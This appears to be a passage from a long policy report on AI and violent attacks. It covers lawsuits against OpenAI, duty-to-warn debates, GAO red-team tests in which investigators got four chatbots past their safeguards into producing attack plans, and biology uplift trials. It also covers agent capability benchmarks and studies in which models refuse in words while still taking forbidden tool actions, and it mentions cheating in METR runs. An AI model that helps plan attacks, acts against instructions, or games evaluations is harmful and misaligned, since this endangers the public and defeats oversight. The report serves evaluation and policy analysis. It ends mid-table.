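The state's lawsuit is also much broader than the shooting. Its ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Much of the complaint is about marketing. The state alleges OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe, including for children, while knowing it was dangerous. Florida could therefore win on some counts without any court deciding that OpenAI should have recognised Ikner's intent. Kveglis (2026), in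 *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, reported that the state asked a judge in September to halt OpenAI's development of new models until the company had added safety measures.

Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation, opened in April after prosecutors read Ikner's chats. The attorney general, James Uthmeier, said in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". That conclusion is premature, because to convict a person who had answered the same questions, prosecutors would normally have to prove what that person knew or intended, and ChatGPT's answers alone would not settle that.

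### A duty to warn

American law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person, but it makes an exception for some relationships. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who detained the man briefly and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he later killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

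People who want a similar duty for AI companies point out that a provider may be the only one who knows of a danger, and that telling the police takes little effort. British Columbia's lawyers wrote that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but depends on what the police would have found and been able to do eight months before the attack. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the law should require companies to report threats. He said the only people now examining the safety systems are those who make money from them.

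The comparison with a therapist is imperfect because a therapist has met the patient and often knows who the intended victim is, while OpenAI has met almost none of its hundreds of millions of users. Lee, a lawyer, calls failure to warn "a real theory, and a difficult one". The theory is strongest when trained staff have already read the messages and concluded that the danger is credible, as the plaintiffs allege happened in the Tumbler Ridge case.

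Privacy is a serious objection to reporting users to the police. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and violent thoughts they will never act on. If they start to fear that the police will visit, some will stop, including a few whom a good reply might have steered towards help. Also, no judge reviews OpenAI's decision to report someone voluntarily, although the company requires a subpoena, court order, search warrant or similar legal process when the police ask for a user's data (OpenAI, 2025).

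OpenAI already scans conversations and has staff read some of them, so a duty to report what they find would add disclosure but not much surveillance, as long as it covers only what a company actually knows. But that limit rewards companies for looking less. Extending the duty to what a company *should* have known removes that reward but encourages companies to read far more of everyone's conversations. A legal minimum standard of monitoring might limit both problems, though lawmakers would have to decide how much reading is enough.

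False accusations are the other main harm to users. CGTN (2026) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson, Kayla Wood, told The Verge the company tries to avoid the unintended consequences of overly broad referrals. In the invented example, a company would report about 1,000 harmless people even after careful review. A police visit would briefly embarrass some of them, but it could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

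Defenders of a duty can answer that reporting someone is not the same as charging them with a crime, and that the first response need not be armed officers. OpenAI already alerts parents who have linked their account to their teenager's when it detects signs of acute distress. In April it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact. Measures like these might suit an angry, undecided teenager much better than a police file. But they would be a poor choice if the family were in danger, and Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother before she went to the school.

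The last objection is that an attacker who expects a chatbot's provider to call the police can switch to an open-weight model at home, where no provider is watching. This is probably true of an organised group with technical help, but it seems less true of impulsive or isolated people, who may not think that far ahead. Van Rootselaar went back to the same product after OpenAI had banned her, even though she had an obvious reason to go elsewhere. That is a single case, so we don't know how common such behaviour is.

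Bans can also drive users away. A user who loses an account learns that the company has noticed, but the ban alone doesn't alert anyone who might intervene. Once a company has decided to ban someone for apparently planning violence, the risk of driving that person away is a weak reason not to tell the police as well.

The case is therefore fairly strong for a narrow duty that applies when trained reviewers find a credible danger, whether or not an attack looks imminent. The case for a broad duty to discover every planner is much weaker, because its drawbacks depend on error rates that outsiders don't know. Companies could help by publishing how many accounts they refer and how many of those the police consider serious. Outsiders could then start to tell whether real referrals are closer to the 1% in the invented example or to the 46%. O'Leary committed OpenAI to working with Canada on transparency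 about its reports.

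## From a written plan to an attack: what the evidence shows

When a chatbot complies with a user who intends violence, the user gets a document. How much the document raises the chance of an attack depends on how good it is, what the user could have found without it, and whether the user can do what it describes. People who say that AI helps terrorists may mean any of five claims, and each needs different evidence.

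| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The AI produced a plan | A record of the conversation |
| The plan is feasible | Experts who check it against real places and materials |
| The plan is better than the person would have managed without AI | A comparison of people working with and without AI |
| The person can carry it out | A trial in which people do the practical work, or a safe substitute for it |
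| Attacks become more frequent or deadlier | Records of attacks over many years, and an estimate of what would have happened without AI |

Evidence for one claim about an AI's plan may not support another. An expert can approve a plan that a beginner could never follow, and a skilled bomber could carry out an AI's plan that was no better than one they could have written themselves.

### Four plans in under 12 hours

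The clearest evidence that chatbots can produce whole plans comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress. In spring 2026 its staff covertly tested the four most-used AI platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They assigned two platforms at random to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, identifies the platforms only by letter.

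| Platform | Method | Location | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bomb in a vehicle | A specific hotel | Exact date and time |
| B | Bomb in a vehicle | A specific convention centre | Exact date and time |
| C | Drone attack on the grid | Specific substations | None |
| D | Firearms attack on the grid | Specific substations | A season of the year |

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) described both grid plans as drone attacks, but GAO's table lists one as using a drone and the other as using firearms.

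Each platform produced its plan in less than 12 hours. The investigators had been willing to spend twice that long, according to Brinsa (2026), whose blog post *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* describes the full report. They posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI and began with ready-made prompts from academic studies and two research organisations. Those prompts failed on all four platforms, so the investigators improvised follow-up questions.

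All four platforms resisted to some degree, by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got past these safeguards with what GAO calls common techniques. Kevin Walsh, who directs the agency's technology audits, said that one company had sorted more than 300 of the prompts by how its model responded. The model gave harmless answers to about a third, refused a third, and redirected a third towards something safer, FedScoop reported.

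In a similar count, OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. He points out that a reviewer grading the answers one by one would pass almost all of them, even though the investigators left with a plan. Even a 0.9% failure rate produces a few failures over hundreds of requests, and much of the plan may have come from answers that each looked acceptable. The failure rate per answer is therefore a poor measure of what a persistent user can collect over several hours.

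### How GAO checked the plans

To judge whether the plans were feasible, the investigators consulted a bomb squad commander from a big-city fire department, ABC News reported. Brinsa adds that they spoke to a specialist from an association of electric companies, visited suggested locations, photographed suggested materials, and checked whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities. According to FedScoop, Walsh said the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attacks on the grid would have an effect.

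The checks also turned up mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes one plan that put roads in the wrong place and another that left out high walls that would have made the targets hard to see. An attacker who visited the site first would probably notice either problem. But the visit would take time and might attract attention, and a beginner might not know how to adapt the plan.

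The agency used "viable" to mean that a person "would likely be able to carry out plans made with the information provided", according to Brinsa. Nobody tested this judgement by having people try. The investigators did not build a device and could not verify every step. Their work is good evidence that the plans were feasible on paper, but much weaker evidence that a typical customer could have carried one out.

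The investigators were also professionals with access to experts, although they pretended to know little about AI. Someone with less experience might not have known what to ask next or which answers to trust. GAO acknowledges that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

GAO also found that the information was not new. The platforms had put existing information together into a plan in hours, rather than the weeks or months it would otherwise take. This comparison bears on whether AI improves on what a person could do alone, but it is the least well supported part of the study. Investigators measured the hours in four tests, one for each platform, but they did not plan the same attack without AI, so the "weeks or months" is an estimate.

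Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, said that a terrorist could now leave an AI platform in under 12 hours with a "concrete playbook" for a deadly attack. The tests support that claim fairly well, at least for a capable and persistent terrorist. She also said it was a question of "when — not if" somebody would use AI to plan and carry out a major attack unless Congress acted. She may be right, but the four successful tests didn't measure how many people will try or how many will succeed.

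### What the companies said

All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. Google noted that the investigators had used earlier models, Mascaro reported. The same would be true of almost any careful study, since this one took about seven months from testing to publication and companies now replace their models faster than that.

Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify the findings. The agency had withheld the prompts and the details of the plans so that nobody could reuse them. This was sensible, but outsiders have to take the quality of the plans largely on trust. According to ABC News, the agency shared its findings with the companies on request, so they were better placed than the public to assess them.

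Anthropic also disputed the comparison between models, according to FedScoop. It is right that the study can't rank the platforms, because each was tested only once, in one scenario, and one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. But if all four tests had the same success rate, four successes out of four would put that rate at 47% or higher, with 95% confidence. It is therefore unlikely that the investigators were merely lucky.

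### Ladders and gates

A plan that is nearly useless to one person can be exactly what another was missing. CSIS explains this with a metaphor of ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how hard it is to reach, not how bad the harm would be. The ladder is whatever the actor can use to get there, such as expertise, money, materials, access and people. Everyone starts with some rungs, and AI can add others by supplying information, writing plans or helping to fix mistakes.

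The bottlenecks are the parts of an attack that AI can't provide. An AI can explain how to enrich uranium, but it can't supply the centrifuges or the uranium. An angry teenager with a good plan may still lack most of what an attack requires, while an organised group without a planner might lack only the plan.

A simple model makes the effect of a bottleneck clearer. Suppose an attack needs several steps, and the person gets through step $i$ with probability $q_i$, given success at the earlier ones:

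$$P(\text{success}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

In a hypothetical attack with three steps, a person has a 20% chance of making a sound plan, a 10% chance of getting the materials and a 50% chance of carrying out the attack if they get that far. Their overall chance of success is 1%. If AI raises the chance of a sound plan to 80%, the overall chance rises to 4%. Someone could truthfully report either that AI had quadrupled the risk or that 96% of attempts would still fail.

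A good planner looks for a way around the hardest step, so a good plan may get past an obstacle that would stop a poor one. If the AI's plan also raised the chance of getting the materials from 10% to 30%, by choosing an approach that needed less, the person would succeed 12% of the time. The usual argument for why plans matter little is that better planning adds nothing if the person has no chance of getting the materials, but this is true only if the better plan needs the same materials.

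Bottlenecks also differ between kinds of attack. CSIS thinks AI has changed hacking fastest because hacking happens entirely on computers. Biological attacks require laboratories and materials, and nuclear weapons require facilities and usually a state. A knife attack has hardly any bottlenecks for AI to remove, so little would stop a person whom AI encouraged or helped to choose a target.

To test a dangerous capability, CSIS recommends first specifying the harm, the actor and what the actor already has. It then recommends identifying which bottleneck the model weakens, how much the model changes speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the expertise required, and which obstacles remain. The covert tests specified the harm in detail, but they described the actor only as a person with limited knowledge of AI. They did not specify whether that person had money, practical skills or accomplices.

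### Planning with and without AI

Researchers can find out how much AI adds by giving it to some people but not others and comparing the results. The best-known studies of this kind concern biology, where developers worry about the worst cases.

In an early study from RAND, an American research institute, small teams played attackers and wrote plans over up to seven weeks (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Some teams could use a language model as well as the internet, and others had only the internet. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups. With only about a dozen teams, the study could have detected only a large difference. It also used models from 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

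Later models did much better at helping people write plans. According to CSIS, AISI found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Such a protocol is a set of written instructions for producing a working virus in the laboratory.

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean 4.7 times as many people succeed. The effect on the success rate depends on how well people do without AI.

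| Success rate with the internet alone | Success rate at 4.7 times the odds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 82% |

In any of these cases, AI would make a substantial difference to what people can write. This is fairly good evidence that AI helped non-experts write a better plan than they would have alone, which the covert tests could not establish. It does not show whether those non-experts could have followed their own protocols.

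### The same question in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group worked with the internet alone, and the other with the internet and AI models. From June to August 2025, the participants attempted a series of practical tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

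Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core of the work. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the one people worried about.

With so few completions, the result is imprecise. A standard calculation puts the true odds ratio between about 0.2 and 3.0, so AI could have cut the odds of finishing by four-fifths or tripled them. But even the upper end is well below the 4.7 for writing a feasible protocol in AISI's study, so the odds of finishing the work probably did not rise by as much.

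There were signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. When the researchers combined the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further through each task. This roughly fits the ladder picture if AI helps with some steps but not the last few.

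A lack of practical skill is probably one reason better protocols did not lead to more finished work. A person can have correct instructions and still contaminate a sample or fail to notice that something has gone wrong. The experts who judged the written protocols may also have passed some that would have failed in practice. The two studies also differed in their participants, their tasks and perhaps their models, so part of the gap may not come from the difference between writing a protocol and carrying it out.

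The laboratory trial suggests that mid-2025 models gave beginners no *large* uplift in completing that kind of work over one summer, though it is sometimes treated as evidence that AI gives no uplift in biology. Those models are now well over a year old, and newer ones may be better at diagnosing a failed step. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have the practical skills. In August 2026 expert researchers used AI to design thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. According to CSIS, they made and tested nearly 300, of which 16 worked. The researchers had specially adapted models and a well-equipped laboratory, so AI was supplying one of the few capabilities they lacked.

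The trial is also weak evidence about attacks with bombs and guns, which require fewer skills. Biological attacks involve unusually severe practical obstacles, and the trial found that AI did not get beginners past them. The covert tests are more relevant to bombs and guns, but they had no comparison group. The strongest experiments therefore cover a rare kind of attack, and the evidence on more common kinds consists mostly of plans that nobody tried to follow.

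This gap is hard to close because researchers can't ask volunteers to attempt a real attack. They could still have people with and without AI plan a fictional attack on a mock site, then have experts grade the plans without knowing who had used AI. They could also test harmless tasks that require similar skills. Even then, volunteers might give up sooner than an attacker because they lack the motive, or be bolder because they don't fear arrest.

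### What former Boko Haram members reported

People who have taken part in attacks can describe aspects of them that experiments cannot reproduce. In research at Cambridge University, Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group that has killed tens of thousands of people in and around north-eastern Nigeria.

*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, summarises research in which interviewees described militants using chatbots to make explosive devices more powerful and to improve their attack skills. They said the militants "use it a lot". The research also described jihadist groups giving their regional affiliates training and guidelines on AI, and easily getting past chatbots' safeguards.

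If these accounts are accurate, they matter because Boko Haram is much closer to the organised group than to the angry teenager. It has weapons, recruits and long experience of attacks, so it could use a modest improvement in its planning or equipment straight away. Training and guidelines also let one skilled user teach others, so the benefit no longer depends on each member's ability.

The interviews are still testimony, and a former member may exaggerate to seem important or to please an interviewer, or may repeat others' claims about operations the member did not see. Repeat interviews let a researcher check whether an account is consistent, though a consistent account can still be wrong. The 27 people interviewed had also left the group, so they are unlikely to be typical of those who stayed.

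Even a truthful interviewee may not know what difference the AI made. Suppose a militant asks a chatbot how to improve a device, changes the device, and later sees a larger explosion. The advice may have caused the improvement, or the group may have obtained better materials or learned from earlier failures. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need records of the group's devices and attacks from before and after it began to use AI, and preferably also records from a similar group that did not use it. So the study is good evidence that an experienced terrorist organisation sees chatbots as useful, but weaker evidence that the group killed more people because of them.

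### Twelve plots

In Europe and North America, the evidence comes mainly from police and courts. ICCT reports "at least eleven" terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI since the beginning of 2025, and its analysis covers twelve. It selected plots in which AI may have played a role in preparing violence, and left out the much more common use of AI to make propaganda.

A dozen plots in under two years show that would-be attackers do use chatbots. The shootings in Tumbler Ridge and at Florida State University also involved ChatGPT users. But we can't tell from a count of AI-assisted plots alone whether AI has made plots more common. As more people use chatbots, more attackers will too. If half of all adults used chatbots and chatbots had no effect on violence, we would still expect about half of attackers to use them.

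The count is also incomplete and hard to correct. Investigators may never learn that an attacker used AI, especially if the person ran an open-weight model at home. The plots police discover may disproportionately involve careless planners, who are less likely to succeed with or without AI. Police may also mention AI because it is new, when they would not mention a search engine.

In late August 2026, Montreal police arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that the suspect had used AI to plan it. The public knows little else about the case. Without the conversations, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the AI refused, gave the suspect something a search would have found, or supplied a missing part of the plan. A count of cases involving AI would include this one whichever of these happened.

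Attempts to build weapons can fail even when people have serious intent and access to an advanced model. In September, Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried unsuccessfully to build missiles with its model, according to ABC News. It would help to know what stopped them, because a refusal by the model, poor advice and a shortage of parts would have very different implications.

### What would have happened without AI?

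Two American cases from 2025 show why this question is difficult. On New Year's Day, an active-duty special forces soldier blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel after shooting himself inside the truck. Local police said he had used ChatGPT while planning. But he already had years of military training and could probably have managed the remaining steps himself. It is hard to argue that he needed a chatbot, although it may have saved him some time.

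In May a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the explosion. The FBI said he had asked an AI program about explosives, and prosecutors charged another man with supplying him with chemicals. If both accounts are right, he might well have been stopped if he couldn't get the chemicals, but without the AI he might only have turned to a search engine. Still, the AI's answers might have saved him from a mistake that would have ruined the attack.

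To estimate AI's effect in a single case, an investigator could ask what the person knew before their first conversation with the AI, whether they changed their plan after an answer, whether they had already looked for the same information elsewhere, and which step they found hardest. A change of plan right after an answer would be much better evidence of uplift than finding a chatbot on their phone. Chat logs often record such changes, so AI use may be easier to study than older forms of help, such as a conversation with an accomplice.

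National statistics avoid the need to judge each case, but attacks are too rare for them to reveal a moderate effect quickly. If AI raised a country's average from 20 attacks a year to 24, random variation alone would still often move the yearly total by four or five. Assuming attacks occur independently, analysts would need about 11 years of data before the change and another 11 after it for the expected difference to reach two standard deviations, a common threshold for statistical significance. Policing, politics and access to weapons would also change over those 22 years, making it harder to attribute the difference to AI.

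The absence of a visible increase in attacks is weak evidence that AI has had no effect. It makes an enormous effect less likely, since a tenfold rise would be obvious within months. But statistical proof of a 20% rise would take decades, and until then developers and governments will have to rely on trials, interviews and individual cases.

### Is it only efficiency?

Sceptics can accept all of this and still argue that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. The London bombers of 2005 carried out their attack without a chatbot. GAO's investigators found that the platforms assembled existing information, and the laboratory trial found no significant gain in finished work. Sceptics can therefore compare AI to the search engine or the mobile phone, which attackers adopted along with everyone else but which did not make terrorism a different kind of problem.

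This describes much of the evidence reasonably well, and it is a good reason to doubt claims that a chatbot turns anyone into a mass killer. But calling the benefit "only efficiency" underestimates what saving several weeks might do. Suppose, for illustration, that planning an attack takes eight weeks and that one in ten of the remaining planners gives up each week. About 43% would finish. If AI cut the planning to a single day, nearly all of them would, so more than twice as many people would reach the next stage without having learned anything that wasn't already public.

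The people who would have given up in week three are plausibly the least committed, and most of them might give up at the next obstacle instead. If all of them did, the faster planning would cause no extra attacks. The effect in this example therefore lies between nothing and a doubling, depending on whether tedium or a lack of resolve usually stops people. I know of no experiment that could settle this easily, but interviews with people who abandoned a plot might help.

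 Their reasons for stopping would show which obstacles matter.

Speed also affects the chance of being caught. Many attackers give hints beforehand, as most people in the Secret Service study did, and friends and family have more time to notice those hints when a plot takes two months instead of two days. But using a chatbot can make an attacker easier to catch, because it can leave a detailed record with a company that might report it.

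CSIS counts a capability as significantly dangerous if it lets more people achieve a harm, and equally if it substantially increases the speed, scale, reliability or concealment with which they can do so. This seems right for groups that are already violent. If an organisation carries out 50 attacks a year that kill ten people each, advice that makes each attack 10% deadlier would lead to another 50 deaths a year, even though it gives the organisation no new abilities.

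## How tools and scaffolds change what a model can and will do

An agent can carry out some steps of a plan itself, which changes what the system can achieve. This may also change which requests the model refuses and how much the user has left to do.

### An agent arranges a choir dinner

Suppose a choir secretary asks an agent to find a room for 40 people on a Saturday in June for less than £800 and email the best options to the committee.

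The scaffold sends the model this goal, standing instructions and a description of each tool it may use: a web search, a page reader and an email account. The model replies with a plan to list nearby halls, check their prices and dates, and write to the committee.

The model then writes a *tool call*, which is short structured text that names a tool and gives details such as the search terms. The model can't search the web by itself, so the scaffold reads the call, runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. If the results show that the cheapest hall is closed for repairs in June, the model revises its plan and looks at another hall.

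Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe this as a loop of planning, acting and observing, and they count a system as an agent only if it has this loop. They call the software that runs the loop a "harness" and keep "scaffold" for additions such as tools and memory, but many writers use "scaffold" for both.

The only information a model has from earlier calls is what the scaffold includes in its input, and the length of that input is limited. On a long task, the scaffold therefore saves notes, such as "parish hall, £450, free on 12 June". An error in a note carries into every later step that relies on it.

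The scaffold may require the secretary's approval before sending the email, or it may send it immediately. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished or when it reaches a limit on time or tokens.

### Ability and affordances

If a secretary disconnects a model's email account, the model can still write a good email but can't send it. Its skill is the same, but its *affordances* have changed. These are the tools, permissions and surroundings that determine what a system can affect. Conversely, a model that is bad at managing money can lose a lot of it once somebody gives it access to a bank account.

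Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, use "capabilities" differently, to mean the actions a system can carry out on its own with the tools it has. By their definition, the choir's agent loses a capability when it loses its email account, though the disagreement is mostly about what the word means.

A list of tools is a poor guide to what an agent can affect. An agent with several search services can still only search, while one connected only to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, may be able to both read a project and change it. Permissions also matter. An agent that drafts an order for a person to approve has much less effect on the world than one that places the order, even if both use the same model.

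### Ten steps at 90%

Long tasks are hard for agents because small failure rates compound. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each step right and a task has ten steps, it completes the task only about 35% of the time, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$.

A scaffold can improve on this by checking each step and retrying once after a failure. If the check catches every failure and the second attempt is as likely to work as the first, the success rate for each step rises to $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$. The agent then completes all ten steps about 90% of the time, although the model is no better at any single attempt.

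Checks are rarely perfect. Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt works, $d$ the chance that the check notices a failure, and $n$ the number of steps. With one retry per step,

$$P(\text{whole task}) = \big(p + (1-p)\,d\,p\big)^n$$

With $p$ at 90%, the results are:

| Steps | No checking | Check catches half of failures | Check catches every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 57% | 90% |
| 32 | 3% | 16% | 72% |
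| 100 | 0.003% | 0.3% | 37% |

The longer the task, the more an agent's success depends on noticing when something has gone wrong. The choir's agent can easily notice that a web page failed to load, but it may never find out that a hall has terrible acoustics.

The calculation also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, even after the first has failed, which is often untrue. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent using GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, was tested on tasks that take human experts between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them and always failed at about a third, so trying again would have helped only with the rest. Some steps also allow no second attempt, because nobody can unsend an email or return unnoticed to a building after setting off its alarm.

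### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take, then gives the same tasks to an agent. The *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting an S-shaped curve, which we can write as

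$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the agent's horizon, $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is 50%. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task. It doesn't say how long the agent runs, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

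METR published measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

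A 50% success rate is not very reliable, though. If, as a rough model, every hour of a task carries the same risk of a mistake that makes the task fail, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. A 50% success rate may be enough for somebody who can easily run the agent again, but probably not for somebody who gets only one chance.

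The exact horizons are also uncertain. METR warned that its previous set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Estimates can also depend on how cheating is counted. METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three robust. The November update added longer tasks, which should make estimates above 16 hours more reliable.

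The trend in time horizons looks more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, each tenfold increase in the horizon need not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks.

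These horizons are probably a poor guide to how models perform on work that no program can mark. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough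 because Naam's extrapolations start from models' scores on a general index, not from direct measurements by METR.

Planning a physical attack resembles the second kind of work more than the first, because no automatic check can confirm that the plan is sound. A working-week horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't show that an agent can do a week's worth of attack planning. It is much better evidence about hacking, which is software work.

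### Kimi K3 in a simulated network

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), shortly before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights.

One test used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking as of June, reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

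A small improvement on each step can turn an agent that rarely finishes all 32 steps into one that usually does. If all 32 steps were equally hard, finishing one time in ten would correspond to a success rate of about 93% per step, and finishing 65% of the time to almost 99%. But TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so step 17 is probably less than halfway in difficulty. One success in ten is also a very imprecise result, compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

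On another test, in which models had to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never gained full control over what the target program runs, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure what the models could do. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the figure of 28.5 describes capability rather than what an ordinary customer would get. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so its 17 steps are much closer to what a user could obtain. A less capable model may therefore be more useful to an attacker whose requests the better models refuse.

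Both figures come from a test whose conditions favored the agents. The network had no defenders, agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts, the designers had built in a route to completing the attack, and the agents started with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it network access.

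Models have improved quickly on this network. AISI reported that with a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 in February 2026. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. In April, AISI announced that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts.

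The number of steps an agent completes doesn't show why it stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or been unable to keep a long task on track. The distinction matters for forecasting because better memory or checking in the scaffold might fix the second problem without any change to the model.

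### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Developers have mostly trained and tested refusals on written replies. A model that has learned to write "I can't help with that" may still use a tool to carry out the request. In *AgentHarm*, a 2024 test of harmful requests to agents, some agents refused after they had used several tools. The test scored refusals and completed harm separately, so its results can't show how often an agent refused and also completed the harmful task.

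In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated tools for jobs such as handling patient records or company finances. In 17,420 runs, most of which involved a forbidden request, a program recorded whether the model attempted the forbidden action and whether its final message refused. All six models sometimes did both. This happened 219 times when the instructions told the model to verify that each action was authorised. That is about one in twenty, if the count covers all the runs with those instructions and a forbidden request.

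Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the last message, so some of these models may have opened the records and then declined to pass them on. Declining at that point would partly protect a patient's privacy, but it would not help if the model had already made a payment. They also treated any use of certain tools as forbidden, which is a strict standard for a model that looked at the records before deciding.

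The share of runs without a forbidden action depended heavily on whether the model's standing instructions stressed safety, encouraged tool use or did neither. It varied by 21 percentage points for the least affected model and 57 for the most affected. Software that blocked forbidden actions reduced leaks of private information from every model, but it did not change the models' disposition, since they attempted those actions just as often.

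Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared the same models with and without tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets that made the same request in a plain chat and with tools available. For the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, they counted how often it made an unsafe tool call when it had tools.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe tool call |
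|---|---|---|
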